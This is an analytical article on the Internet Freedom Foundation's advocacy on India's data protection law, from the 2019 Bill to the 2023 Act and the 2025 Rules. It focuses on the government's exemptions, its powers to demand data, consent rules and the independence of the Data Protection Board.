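# The Internet Freedom Foundation on India's data protection law, from the 2019 Bill to the 2023 Act and its Rules

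## How the law was made and what IFF said at each stage

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) is an Indian non-profit that does research, runs public campaigns and brings court cases on digital rights. It grew out of SaveTheInternet.in, a campaign for net neutrality. Since May 2018 it has run SaveOurPrivacy, a campaign in which civil society groups press for a data protection law and surveillance reform. Verma, Bhandari and colleagues (2020), in *A public brief and analysis on the Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019*, report that close to 11,000 individuals and 27 organisations supported the campaign. These supporters had pledged support for seven privacy principles and a model law, the Indian Privacy Code, which members of Parliament had twice introduced without government backing.

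A data protection law governs what others may do with information about a person. It places duties on whoever decides why and how the data is processed (the "data fiduciary" in Indian legislation) and gives rights to the person the data is about (the "data principal"), such as the right to see and correct it. A regulator hears complaints and imposes penalties. In India, the most contentious question has been how far such a law should bind the government.

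On 24 August 2017, the Supreme Court held in Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India that privacy is a fundamental constitutional right. The state may limit the right, but any limit must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and use necessary and proportionate means. IFF has assessed each later text against this proportionality test. A few weeks before the judgment, the government had appointed a committee under a retired Supreme Court judge, B.N. Srikrishna, which delivered a report and a draft bill in July 2018. *The Withdrawal of the Proposed Data Protection Law Is a Pragmatic Move* (Burman, 2022) describes how the committee adapted the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covered both companies and government, with narrow exceptions for government, and proposed a single regulator, the Data Protection Authority.

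### The 2019 Bill and the committee's rewrite

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) took comments on the Srikrishna draft until October 2018. It published neither the comments nor its reasons for changing the draft. IFF complained about this, and did so again with later drafts. The Personal Data Protection Bill, or 2019 Bill, reached the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, on 11 December 2019 and went to a Joint Parliamentary Committee the next day. The government kept the framework of the 2018 draft but, according to Burman, widened its own exemptions, gave itself the power to requisition non-personal data (data that does not identify anyone), and added duties for social media companies.

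IFF responded in January 2020 with a ten-point brief. The Bill's preamble listed the growth of the digital economy alongside privacy, and IFF's first point was that it should name the protection of personal data, against the state as well as companies, as the overriding aim. Several of the other points follow from this one. If privacy comes first, the law should not include the power to requisition non-personal data (clause 91) or the "sandbox" (clause 40), which would relax the rules while companies try out new products. Verma and colleagues recommended deleting both.

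IFF also wanted an express bar on refusing essential services to people who withhold data, because officials had already denied people food rations and medical aid. Clause 25 let the regulator decide whether victims of a data breach should be told about it, and IFF wanted them to be told as a rule. The Bill gave people no right to seek exemption from automated decisions, so IFF asked for one. It also asked Parliament to remove the requirement that large social media companies offer users "voluntary" account verification, because whistleblowers and victims of sexual assault often depend on anonymity.

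The 2019 Bill's data localisation rules required companies to store "sensitive" personal data in India even if they also sent it abroad. "Critical" personal data, which the government would define later, could leave the country only in narrow cases. IFF opposed any duty to store or process data only in India, partly out of concern for trade and partly out of concern that the state could access the data more easily. The brief also covered the exemption of government agencies, the appointment of the regulator and the effect on the Right to Information Act 2005 (RTI Act), which have since become the three main points of dispute.

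The committee took two years. Its report of 16 December 2021 contained a rewritten text, the Data Protection Bill, or 2021 Bill. The committee dropped "Personal" from the title because it had extended the law to non-personal data. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Joint Parliamentary Committee Report Summary*, it had concluded that the two kinds of data could not be separated. The committee also added the words "to ensure the interest and security of the State" to the preamble.

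IFF thought the preamble had become worse. In its analysis, which the trade magazine Voice&Data excerpted as *Key Takeaways From The Joint Parliamentary Committee (Jpc) Report*, it argued that security aims do not belong in a data protection law and that the new wording weakened the primacy of the individual's privacy. IFF had recommended that the Data Protection Authority regulate non-personal data, since analysts can often trace it back to people, but it objected to clause 92, which left the government free to make its own policies on such data outside the law. IFF also pointed out that the committee had contradicted itself on social media. The committee had written that regulating these platforms was a separate subject needing its own deliberation, but then recommended that platforms verify every user who applied and be held responsible for content from unverified accounts.

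IFF welcomed the addition of the word "individual" to the preamble, a provision for handling a person's data rights after death, and a clearer way for ordinary people to complain to the regulator and seek compensation.

### Why IFF regretted the end of a bill it disliked

In July 2022, when the 2021 Bill seemed about to come before Parliament, Panjiar and Waghre wrote for IFF in *A Public Brief on the Data Protection Bill, 2021* that "our feelings could not be more mixed". They argued that India badly needed a law, but that this one would serve the government and large corporations far better than it would serve users. They urged readers to press their representatives for a better text. About three weeks later, on 3 August, the government withdrew the 2019 Bill from Parliament, which also ended the committee's 2021 rewrite.

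IFF wrote to the minister about the withdrawal, which it called "extremely concerning" in its account of the letter, *Concerned about the withdrawal of the Data Protection Bill, 2021*. IFF had campaigned to amend the bill, not to have it withdrawn. Five years had passed since the Puttaswamy judgment and four since the Srikrishna report, and the withdrawal discarded the long review without putting anything in its place. People would remain without the protections that even a flawed law offered. IFF also did not know what would come next. News reports mentioned a "comprehensive legal framework" that might also cover cybersecurity and non-personal data, and IFF asked the minister to put rights at its centre and to draft it openly.

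Burman, then at the think tank Carnegie India, thought the withdrawal sensible because a privacy bill had gradually become a law about everything to do with data, and neither the Srikrishna committee nor the government had analysed what it would cost. Large technology firms already complied with foreign data laws and would have paid only a little more, while small Indian businesses would have had to build their compliance from scratch. Above all, he doubted that the regulator could cope. The GDPR had consolidated decades of European rules, case law and regulatory experience. India had almost none of this, and Burman expected a new Authority with such a wide remit either to overreach or to do too little.

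Although IFF and Burman reached different verdicts, both had wanted social media regulation and the clauses on the digital economy out of the bill. They disagreed about the regulator, which IFF wanted stronger and Burman feared would have too much power for its capacities, and about how much harm delay would do. IFF's worry about delay has proved well founded, since the main duties under the law that Parliament eventually passed start in May 2027, four years and nine months after the bill's withdrawal. In Burman's favour, the new law dropped most of the extra subjects. It will not be clear whether it is also cheaper for small firms until those duties apply to them.

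### The short law

MeitY published the replacement, the 2022 draft, on 18 November 2022. It had about 30 clauses, where earlier versions had more than 90, and covered only personal data in digital form. It dropped the verification of social media users and the requirement to store data in India.

Waghre, Krishnesh and Jain, in *IFF's first read of the draft Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022*, praised some provisions. Data fiduciaries would have to tell both the regulator and the people affected about every breach, and could not track children or aim advertising at them (though the government could grant exceptions). But they criticised how much the short draft left out. They counted 18 uses of the phrase "as may be prescribed", each leaving something for the government to settle later by rules. Companies would no longer have to tell people who would receive their data, how long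 they would keep it, or whether it would go abroad. Data principals could also be fined up to ₹10,000 for breaking new duties, such as not filing frivolous complaints. IFF found it worrying that a law meant to protect individuals would punish them.

IFF also objected to the consultation itself, because MeitY's notice stated that "no public disclosure of the submissions will be made". IFF argued that this secrecy would weaken public trust in the drafting. Confidentiality may, however, let people write more candidly. Anushka Jain, a lawyer at IFF, told Media India Group that IFF would ask for the recall of the draft, because nobody could fully assess a bill that left so much for later (*IFF calls for withdrawal of revised draft on Digital Personal Data Protection*, 2022). IFF also asked the ministry to publish its working papers and the minutes of its internal meetings.

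The Lok Sabha passed the revised bill on 7 August 2023. The discussion lasted 52 minutes and nine members took part, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation's *#ParliamentUpdate*. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the house that the bill had gone through thorough consultation, that its language was simple, and that people could get notices in 22 languages. One member, Ritesh Pandey, complained that "as may be prescribed" now occurred 26 times in a 20-page bill. Vaishnaw replied that the rules would have to stay within the limits of the law. The bill became the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (the Act) on 11 August.

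The government's case for a short law is that people can read it. Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), an official explainer, calls this approach SARAL, Hindi for "simple" and an acronym for Simple, Accessible, Rational and Actionable. It says the law uses plain language and illustrations so that citizens and businesses can follow it easily. This is a real merit, and IFF had itself complained of privacy policies full of legalese, but it does not answer the objection about unfinished provisions. A reader of the Act in August 2023 could learn that a company must report a breach, but had to wait for the rules to learn in what form.

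### The Rules and the argument over consultation

MeitY published the first draft of the Rules on 3 January 2025, after a wait of almost seventeen months. Within days, IFF described them as "too little, too vague and too late". According to Moneylife's *DPDP Rules Are Too Little, Too Vague and Too Late* (2025), IFF objected to undefined terms such as "reasonable safeguards", the discretion left to the government, weak oversight, and the state's broad permission to process data when issuing benefits and licences. It also feared that the rules on parental consent for children would eventually lead to compulsory age checks, with government identity documents tied to every online account.

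Apar Gupta, IFF's founder, thought the vagueness was deliberate. He said in Outlook India's *Explained* that the government "does not want to be limited". *Explained* also gave the opposing view of other lawyers, that detailed rules would stop companies from making their own judgments about risk.

In March 2025 IFF sent the ministry a detailed submission by Gupta, Garg and colleagues (2025), *IFF's Response to MEITY on the Draft Data Protection Rules*. IFF called for shorter, phased deadlines and, as The Secretariat's *Holes In Digital Data Protection Rules* reported, for the complete removal of draft Rule 22, on government demands for data. It warned that the draft provision on transfers abroad might be stricter than the Act. On the rules for children, it criticised the ministry for not specifying how companies should check age or parental consent, and warned that this gap could lead to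 age barriers across the internet. These two points conflict, because the most definite rule the ministry could have written, a compulsory age check, is the one IFF most feared.

MeitY notified the final 2025 Rules in November 2025. The Press Information Bureau reported that the consultation, which included meetings in seven cities, including Delhi and Guwahati, had drawn 6,915 inputs, and that these inputs had played a key part in shaping the Rules. The industry bodies Nasscom-DSCI praised the ministry's "constructive, consultative approach". IFF said that the final Rules reflected little of what it and others had proposed, and that the process had lacked transparency from the start.

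The number of inputs is evidence that many people took part, but it does not measure how much they influenced the Rules. On that point, the industry statement supports IFF more than the ministry, since Nasscom-DSCI also observed that the final Rules "largely preserve the structure and policy choices of the draft framework". A ministry may listen to everyone and still keep its draft, but it could show that it had listened by publishing the submissions with its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. IFF has been asking for roughly this since the 2018 consultation.

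IFF was slightly more positive about the 2025 Rules than about the draft, in a statement that NewsClick's *DPDP Rules* printed in full. It called the Rules "an important institutional milestone" and noted that they require notices in plain language and set a ninety-day limit for dealing with grievances. But it said that ordinary users "still lack a rights centred data protection legal framework". Companies still need not tell people who will receive their data or how long the companies will keep it, a gap IFF had pointed out in 2022. IFF also objected to Rule 8(3), which requires data fiduciaries to keep personal data and logs of its processing for at least a year for possible use by the state. In its view, this reverses the principle that one should hold no more data than the purpose requires.

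IFF's proposals went beyond the Rules. It wanted Parliament to amend the Act to restore the RTI Act, exempt journalism, make the regulator independent and narrow the state's powers. Later, in October 2026, the minister denied any intention of curtailing press freedom and invited editors to raise their concerns with him, according to Hindustan Times' *Vaishnaw seeks open discussions with editors on DPDP concerns* (2026).

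### What IFF asked for and what happened

IFF's record is mixed outside the three main disputes. In the table, a "significant" data fiduciary is one the government singles out for extra duties, for instance because of how much data it handles.

| Matter | IFF's position | Outcome in the Act and the 2025 Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Data localisation | No duty to store or process data only in India (2020) | Largely met. Data may go abroad unless the government restricts the destination (section 16), but the government can order significant data fiduciaries to keep chosen data in India (Rule 13) |
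| Verification of social media users | Remove the scheme (2020) | Met. The Act has no such scheme, though IFF fears that age checks could have a similar effect |
| Breach notices to individuals | Make disclosure the rule (2020) | Met on paper. Data fiduciaries must tell each affected person (section 8(6) and Rule 7), from May 2027 |
| Automated decisions | Add a right to seek exemption from them (2020) | Not met. The Act gives no such right |
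| Duties and fines on data principals | Objected to both (2022) | Not met. The duties remain (section 15), with a fine of up to ₹10,000 |

IFF did not necessarily cause the changes it had asked for. Businesses had their own reasons to want localisation gone, and Burman had complained that companies could not estimate its cost while "critical" data was undefined. Hasan Khurshid, a legal journalist, told Media India Group that lobbying by multinational companies had ended the strict transfer rules. He offered no evidence, but lobbying is at least as likely an explanation as a campaign by a non-profit. Lobbying is a weaker explanation for breach notices, because they burden companies, which face penalties of up to ₹200 crore (₹2 billion) for failing to give one. If IFF and its allies changed the government's mind on anything in the table, it was most likely breach notices, though other countries'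 laws offered the same model and the ministry has published nothing that would settle the matter.

### When the law takes effect

The government is bringing the Act into force in three steps, but published dates for them differ by a day. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules* gives 14 November 2025, 14 November 2026 and 14 May 2027, while Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* counts from 13 November 2025.

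The provisions setting up the regulator, now called the Data Protection Board (sections 18 to 26), took effect immediately. The Wire reported that section 44(3), which amends the RTI Act, did too. The rule on consent managers, companies through which a person can give, review and withdraw consent in one place, takes effect after a year. Nearly everything else takes effect after eighteen months, including almost all of sections 3 to 17, which cover consent, security, breach notices, the rights of data principals and the exemptions.

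In January 2026 MeitY proposed to shorten parts of this timetable. IFF had asked for shorter deadlines, but not these ones. According to Takshashila Institution's *MeitY considers reducing DPDPA compliance timelines* (2026), the ministry wanted Rule 23, which lets the government demand data from companies, and the exemptions in section 17(2) to take effect immediately. The duty to retain data for government access would start after three months, and the extra duties of significant data fiduciaries after twelve. The proposal did not bring forward the general rights of data principals. Takshashila thought the plan was reckless towards small firms, and an industry executive told Business Standard that the shorter deadline would be very difficult for any data fiduciary in India.

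The eighteen-month date for the main duties has not changed. A government order later in 2026 dealt with consent for children and people with disabilities and with data audits, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026). At the end of November, *Finance world resets for data privacy rules, faces DPDP compliance test* (Mohan, 2026) still gave May 2027 as the date for full enforcement. The consent manager rule, due in 2026, also took effect on time, on 13 November (Nisha Verma, *DPDP Dilemma*, 2026). Consent managers must apply to the Data Protection Board for registration, but as of 14 November the government had not finalised any appointments to the Board, a ministry official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026).

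## The government's power to exempt its own agencies

Every version of the law since 2019 has let the central government exempt its own agencies by executive decision. The Srikrishna committee's 2018 draft was much narrower. Its section 42, quoted in Business Today, allowed exemptions only for the security of the state, and required the data processing to be authorised by an Act of Parliament and "necessary for, and proportionate to, such interests being achieved". The later texts dropped these conditions, and IFF has been asking for similar ones ever since.

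### How the clause changed

Clause 35 of the 2019 Bill widened the grounds for exemption. *Bill No. 373 of 2019* (2019) let the central government exempt any government agency from all or any of the law's provisions where it thought this "necessary or expedient". The grounds were India's sovereignty and integrity, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, and preventing incitement to related offences for which the police can arrest without a warrant. "Expedient" is a low bar, since a step can be expedient without being needed. The government had to record its reasons in writing, and the agency had to follow whatever procedure, safeguards and oversight the government later set by rules.

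The Joint Parliamentary Committee kept the clause in its 2021 Bill and specified that the procedure must be "just, fair, reasonable and proportionate". IFF replied that these words governed how an agency would behave once exempt but did not limit the grounds for exempting it. The government could still have exempted an agency because it found this expedient, and an orderly set of instructions would have satisfied the new wording. The wording did give the courts a standard to enforce, but the next draft omitted it.

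Clause 18(2)(a) of the 2022 draft kept the grounds for exemption in clause 35 of the 2021 Bill but dropped the written reasons, the procedure, the safeguards and the oversight. Waghre and colleagues wrote that it replicated clause 35, which is right about the grounds but understates how much the draft removed. The draft also replaced "agency of the Government" with "instrumentality of the State". PRS Legislative Research notes in its briefing on the bill, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023*, that the constitutional meaning of "the State" includes state governments, local bodies, and authorities and companies set up by the government.

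Parliament kept this wording in section 17(2)(a) of the Act and extended it. The official text, India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), also exempts the central government's processing of any data that an exempted body passes to it. The exemption is from the whole Act, whereas an order under clause 35 could have been limited to some provisions and to specified data. *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026), by the law firm ELP, adds that the Act does not require exemptions to be limited in time or to certain categories, or to come with safeguards.

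The Act is more open than the 2019 Bill in one respect. The government must exempt a body by a notification published in the Official Gazette, whereas clause 35 of the Bill required only an order. The public should therefore learn which bodies are exempt, though not why. Parliament has no formal part in the decision. Section 41 requires the government to lay its rules and some notifications before both houses, but not exemption notifications.

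### IFF's argument and its remedy

IFF first objects to the grounds for exemption, which Waghre and colleagues called excessively vague and broad. This is the weakest part of its case. Although "public order" can be read broadly, the list closely follows the constitutional grounds for limiting free speech, which the courts have interpreted for decades.

IFF's objection about who decides is harder to answer. Verma and colleagues wrote in 2020 that clause 35 made the central government the "judge and adjudicator of its own cause", because the same body sought and granted the exemption. The government also did not have to show that an exemption was necessary or proportionate to the threat. The only safeguard Verma and colleagues counted was the requirement to give written reasons, which was dropped two years later.

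The last step in the argument is that other laws would do little to restrain an agency exempted from the data protection law. Verma and colleagues argued that most Indian intelligence agencies lack institutional oversight and that no law clearly defines their powers. PRS Legislative Research's *The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019* describes the phone-tapping rules then in force. Only the home secretary of the central or a state government could order an interception, and officials had to destroy the records within six months unless they still needed them. But these rules left the decision to a senior official instead of a judge, and they covered intercepted messages, not the large databases that agencies build or obtain from others. IFF concluded that exempting agencies in these conditions would expose people to mass surveillance.

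In 2020, the Internet Freedom Foundation proposed adding a full chapter on surveillance reform to the 2019 Bill. The law would name the agencies that carry out surveillance and interception, and bind them to its provisions. They would need permission from a judicial authority, preferably a special bench or tribunal of High Court judges, and even emergency surveillance would have to be necessary and proportionate. A new office inside the Data Protection Authority would supervise them. The government's own draft privacy bills had already covered data protection and surveillance together, until the effort stalled in 2014.

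Part of this plan no longer fits, because the Act replaced the proposed Authority with a Board that only decides complaints and imposes penalties. In its November 2025 statement, printed by NewsClick, IFF asked more generally for oversight by "an independent authority" and for separate reform of surveillance law. Prior judicial approval is still practical. According to PRS Legislative Research, the United Kingdom's home minister issues warrants for intelligence and law enforcement agencies to process bulk personal datasets, but a Judicial Commissioner must approve each warrant first.

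### A police database before and after a notice

Suppose a state police force issues certificates confirming that people have no criminal record. With the applicants' consent, it stores their names, addresses, photographs and fingerprints in a database, which it also uses to investigate crimes. The table shows what the Act would require of the force once its main provisions apply.

| Duty or right | Issuing certificates, no notice | Investigating crimes, no notice | After an exemption notice |
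|---|---|---|---|
| Give notice and obtain consent (sections 5 and 6) | Yes | No | No |
| Keep data accurate when using it for decisions (section 8(3)) | Yes | No | No |
| Take reasonable security measures (section 8(5)) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tell people about a breach (section 8(6)) | Yes | No | No |
| Erase data it no longer needs (section 8(7)) | No | No | No |
| Let people see their data (section 11) | Yes | No | No |
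| Correct errors on request (section 12) | Yes | No | No |
| Answer complaints before the Board (section 27) | Yes | Only about security | No |

The middle column is nearly empty because section 17(1)(c) already exempts work on offences from most duties. For a detective's files, a notice would mainly remove the duty to keep the data secure and the Board's power to hear a complaint about it. It would change more in the force's routine administration, where people would lose almost every protection in the table. If the force then sent the database to the home ministry, the ministry's use of it would be exempt too.

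Even the first column overstates the protection the Act gives. Only people who have consented to the processing have the rights to see and correct their data. The Act often allows collection without consent, and if the police had collected the same data that way, those entries would also read "No". Section 17(4) separately exempts all public bodies from the duty to erase data.

The last column is based on ELP's reading of section 17(2)(a), under which a notice covers everything the force does. On a narrower reading, "in the interests of" could describe the processing rather than the decision to notify. The certificates would then stay under the Act, because issuing them has little to do with national security. The drafting does not settle which reading is correct, and the difference for an applicant would be considerable.

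### Processing without consent

The state can also avoid asking for consent without any notice. Section 7 lists "certain legitimate uses" that do not need consent. Under section 7(b), a public body may use a person's data to provide a subsidy, benefit, service, certificate, licence or permit if the person has consented to such processing for any earlier benefit, or if the data is already in a government database that the central government has notified for the purpose. In the Act's illustration, a pregnant woman enrols in a maternity scheme, and the government then uses her data to check whether she qualifies for other benefits. Section 7(c) extends this to any function of the state under any Indian law.

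The Srikrishna committee had a good argument for some of this. As PRS Legislative Research summarises it, a person who needs a benefit that only the state provides cannot really refuse, so her consent would be meaningless. That argument justifies processing her data without consent, but not reusing it for something else. In 2023, PRS objected that the bill removed purpose limitation, the principle that data collected for one purpose should be used only for that purpose, and that officials could combine records from several schemes into profiles of citizens. It had also pointed out that the 2019 Bill would let a state-owned insurer process customers' data without consent, while its private competitors would need consent.

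IFF wanted any processing without consent to serve a strictly limited purpose, with no power to add purposes later by rules. It got part of what it wanted. The 2022 draft would have treated people as having consented to processing "in public interest" and for other "fair and reasonable" purposes that the government might prescribe. The Act includes neither category. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) also require public bodies processing data under section 7(b) to use only the data they need, keep it only as long as they need it, secure it, and tell people whom to contact. These requirements restore some of the limit on retention that section 17(4) removes, but they do not extend to the wider power in section 7(c).

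One of IFF's criticisms of these standards does not match the final text. In a November 2025 statement, IFF said that Rule 5 lets public bodies treat an application for a benefit as a request to open or use a "user account", and warned that "techno-legal measures" in Rules 20 and 22 could help expand centralised identifiers. Rule 5 does not mention user accounts. The measures in Rules 20 and 22 concern how the Board and the appeal tribunal hold proceedings remotely.

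### Offences and favoured firms

Section 17(1)(c) applies when someone processes data "in the interest of" preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting an offence or a breach of any law. It requires no notice or official approval, and private companies can rely on it as well as the police. The neighbouring exemptions for legal claims and for courts apply only where the processing is "necessary", but Section 17(1)(c) omits that word. The equivalent clause in the 2019 Bill at least required a specific, clear and lawful purpose. PRS Legislative Research accepted at the time that investigators could hardly ask suspects for consent, but saw no reason to let them also collect more data than they need or keep it longer than necessary.

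Anandan (2026), in *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*, describes a current example, a member of Parliament's challenge to the Delhi police's use of live facial recognition, smart glasses and fingerprint collection on protesters at Jantar Mantar, the capital's main protest site. Anandan argues that once the Act is in force, it will have "nothing to say" about such processing. This is a slight overstatement, because the police would still have to secure the data. However, protesters would have no right under the Act to learn what the police held or to have it corrected.

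Section 17(3) also lets the government exempt private companies, including startups, from several duties, such as giving notice, erasing data and letting people see what the company holds. The government chooses the companies taking into account the volume and nature of the data they process. Waghre and colleagues warned that the government could use the 2022 version arbitrarily. That version also let it lift duties towards children, which section 17(3) no longer covers, although section 9 has its own exceptions. PRS Legislative Research said that exempted companies would still need informed consent, and questioned how anyone could give it without a notice explaining what data the company will collect and why.

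Section 17(5) is wider still. For five years after it takes effect, which should mean until May 2032, the government may exempt any data fiduciary or class of them from any provision of the Act, for whatever period it chooses. The Act names no grounds for using this power. Because the Act counts the state as a "person" who can be a data fiduciary, the government could apparently use section 17(5) to exempt a public body without citing security.

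### Demands for data

Section 36 lets the central government require any data fiduciary or internet intermediary to furnish information "for the purposes of this Act". Rule 23 (Rule 22 in the draft) makes this much broader than an ordinary power to check compliance. The government may demand information so that public bodies can use personal data for sovereignty or security, or to perform any function under any law. It may also demand information to decide which companies should have the extra duties of significant data fiduciaries. If disclosure would likely harm sovereignty or security, the government may forbid the company to tell anyone, including the person concerned, without written permission.

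In its statement, IFF called this an "unchecked power" and warned that the government could use it to obtain user data "en masse" from a platform or telecom provider. The final rule does not require the government to show that a demand is necessary or to get a judge's approval, and no independent body reviews the demands afterwards. IFF had wanted the draft rule deleted. It now asks the government either to withdraw Rule 23 or to limit it to security and law enforcement needs, under independent oversight.

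The Rules restrict who may demand data. For functions under other laws, the person making the demand must be authorised by the applicable law, so this part may add little to powers officials already have. For security, the schedule refers to designated officers of the state or of bodies notified under section 17(2)(a). An exemption notice could therefore both release an agency from the Act and qualify its officers to demand data from companies.

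It is doubtful whether security work counts as a purpose "of this Act", so a court could find that the rule exceeds the section it rests on. But people may struggle to bring such a case if they never learn of the demand. Even without a secrecy order, under section 11(2) a company need not tell a customer that it gave her data to an authorised body that had asked in writing for help with an investigation.

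### The government's reply

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister, defended the exemptions in the Lok Sabha in August 2023. According to the Internet Freedom Foundation's account of the debate, he said that the government cannot be bound by consent and permissions during natural disasters or while it is apprehending criminals. He also compared the bill favourably with the GDPR, saying that the bill has four exemptions and the GDPR has 16.

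Other provisions already let rescuers act without waiting for consent forms. Section 7(h) permits processing without consent during disasters and breakdowns of public order, and section 17(1)(c) covers processing to investigate or prosecute offences. Neither removes the duty to keep data secure. The minister's examples therefore justify those provisions but offer little support for section 17(2)(a), which lifts every duty at once.

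The comparison with Europe does not help him much either, because the number of exemptions does not show how broad they are. Anandan points out that a European government can restrict privacy rights under Article 23 of the GDPR only through a legislative measure that is necessary and proportionate and that sets out its scope and safeguards. A separate directive regulates the police. National security lies outside the GDPR, so India is not unusual in treating it differently. The UK's data protection law has similar exemptions for security and defence, but a second law there controls what the agencies do. India still has no such law, though PRS Legislative Research notes that the Srikrishna committee expected one that would limit the purposes for which agencies use data and how long they keep it.

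P.P. Chaudhary, the ruling party member who chaired the Joint Parliamentary Committee, said in an interview carried by WebJosh's *Data Protection Bill* that revealing the reasons for an exemption would endanger the state. Publishing them may well do so, but clause 35 required the government only to record its reasons, and a judge could examine them in private.

Vaishnaw also told the house that the bill followed the principle of legality, and he defended its change to the RTI Act as consistent with the Puttaswamy judgment. This points to the best defence of section 17(2)(a), that the Constitution applies whatever the Act provides. A notice would only lift the Act's restrictions. It would not authorise surveillance, and an exempted agency would still have to respect the fundamental right to privacy. That is correct, but a person would have to discover the processing and then go to a High Court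 or the Supreme Court, without being able to rely on the specific duties that the notice had removed. The government's explainer, from the Press Information Bureau, describes the Act as "a full framework for the protection of digital personal data", but this is fair only for bodies that the Act still binds.

The proportionality test is a more exact way to judge the exemption. The Centre for Internet and Society's *An Annotated Version of the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019* defines a proportionate measure as one that suits its goal, has no less restrictive but equally effective alternative, and does not affect the person disproportionately. National security is plainly a legitimate goal. Excusing an agency from notifying its suspects serves that goal, but excusing it from securing its files does not, since a leak could damage national security. The Act also contains a less restrictive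 alternative in section 17(1), which lifts most duties but keeps security and accountability in place.

PRS Legislative Research had similar doubts, but did not call the provision unconstitutional. In 1996 the Supreme Court required the government to establish that any phone tap was necessary and to limit the use and storage of the results. The exemptions remove similar duties, and an agency could use them to build what PRS calls a "360-degree profile" of a citizen from data held across government. A notice that named one agency and one purpose, and gave reasons, might well pass the test, but the government does not have to write its notices that way. On the current text, IFF has the stronger argument about necessity and the government has the stronger one about consent.

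The government does not appear to have exempted any agency by notice so far. Anandan mentions none in an October 2026 survey of the exemptions, and section 17 does not take effect until May 2027. MeitY's proposal to bring section 17(2) forward would have let the government exempt agencies more than a year before people gained any rights against them.

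## Whether the Data Protection Board is independent

People will be able to complain to the Data Protection Board about how a public body handles their data, unless the government has exempted that body from the Act. The state holds data on almost everyone in India through taxes, welfare schemes and identity documents, so it will be one of the largest data fiduciaries the Board supervises. IFF's main objection is that the government chooses the Board's members, who will decide complaints against it.

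A regulator's independence depends on who appoints its members, how long they serve, who can remove them, who funds it and who can give it orders. A member who depends on a minister for reappointment may hesitate to fine his department, even if nobody tells her to be lenient.

### The earlier designs

Under the 2018 draft, the Chief Justice of India or another Supreme Court judge would have sat on the committee that recommended members of the regulator, the Data Protection Authority, to the government, according to The Logical Indian's *All You Need To Know About Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019*. The committee would also have included officials and outside experts.

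The 2019 Bill removed the judge and the experts from the selection committee. Under clause 42, the cabinet secretary, the IT secretary and the law secretary would have recommended the Data Protection Authority's chairperson and six members, according to BYJU'S's *Personal Data Protection Bill* (2019). Verma and colleagues objected that a law meant to protect people's data from the government could not leave the choice of regulator entirely to the government. Clause 86 also bound the Authority to follow the government's directions on policy. IFF wanted this power removed, though it can be defended on the grounds that ministers answer to Parliament for policy.

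The Joint Parliamentary Committee's 2021 Bill slightly improved the selection process but gave the government much broader power to direct the Authority. It added the Attorney General and an independent expert to the selection committee. The Wire's *What the JPC Report on the Data Protection Bill Gets Right* considered this a limited answer to the concern about independence, and the Attorney General is the government's chief lawyer. The Bill also stopped limiting the government's directions to questions of policy, so the Authority would have had to obey them on any matter. On its face, that could have included how to decide a particular complaint.

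The 2022 draft replaced the Authority with a Board and left its size, composition, selection and removal to later rules. The government would also have appointed the Board's chief executive. Waghre and colleagues argued that a Board overseeing government agencies had to be "fundamentally independent from the executive's control", and that this one might reproduce the government's hierarchy. The Act addressed part of this criticism by dropping the chief executive and setting out the members' term and the grounds for removing them.

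### What the Act and the Rules provide

The central government appoints the Board's chairperson and members. Under Rule 17 of the *DPDP Rules 2025* (The Gazette of India, 2025), two committees recommend names to it. The cabinet secretary, India's most senior civil servant, heads the committee for the chairperson, which also includes the law secretary, the IT secretary (MeitY's top official) and two experts. The IT secretary heads the committee for the other members, which also includes the law secretary and two experts.

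Officials therefore outnumber the experts on the first committee and equal them on the second. The government also picks the experts, from any field it considers useful to the Board. Neither committee has to include a judge. The government must consider whether the people recommended are suitable, but Rule 17 does not expressly require it to accept a recommendation or explain a refusal.

Members serve for two years, and the government may reappoint them. Clause 43 of the 2019 Bill had proposed five years without a second term, so members would not have had to think about renewal. Two years is also short, because the Board has six months to complete an inquiry and can extend this by three months at a time. A member could be handling a difficult case against a ministry while the government decides whether to reappoint her. For a year after leaving, members need the government's approval to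 take any job. This may stop them from moving straight to companies they have judged, but it also gives the government another favour to grant or refuse.

Section 21 of the Act, in the text published by India Code, allows the government to remove a Board member for insolvency, conviction for an offence that the government considers to involve moral turpitude, incapacity, a conflicting interest, or abuse of office that makes it harmful to the public for the member to stay. The government must hear the member first. These grounds are reasonable, and none of them covers an unwelcome decision. But the government decides whether a member meets them, without a judge or outside panel.

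The Rules add a less visible form of control by applying much of the civil service's disciplinary code, including its provisions on suspension and penalties, to the chairperson and members (Fifth Schedule). If the government could suspend a member under this code, it might not need to prove any of the grounds in section 21. A court might hold that the Rules cannot add to the Act in this way, but the member would have to bring the case.

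The Act bars the government from reducing members' pay after appointing them, but the Board has no independent income. Its fines go into the Consolidated Fund of India, the government's main account. This is sensible, since a regulator that kept its fines would have a reason to impose more of them, but it leaves the Board dependent on the ministry. According to PAI's *DPDP Rules 2025 + Data Protection Board* (2025), an entry in an online policy tracker, the Board's money is a line in MeitY's budget. The ministry allotted ₹5 crore for 2025-26, later revised to ₹2 crore, and ₹10 crore for 2026-27. The salaries of a chairperson and four members would take about a quarter of the 2026-27 allotment. The maximum fine for a single security failure is ₹250 crore, so a large company could justify spending more on one case than the Board has for the year.

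The Board also needs the government's approval to appoint staff. The Rules let it borrow staff from ministries, state governments and other public bodies for up to five years, or from the National Institute for Smart Government. Many of these people will presumably return to their old employers. The Rules do not prevent the Board from assigning a complaint against a ministry to an official on loan from that ministry, although the Board could adopt its own rule against this.

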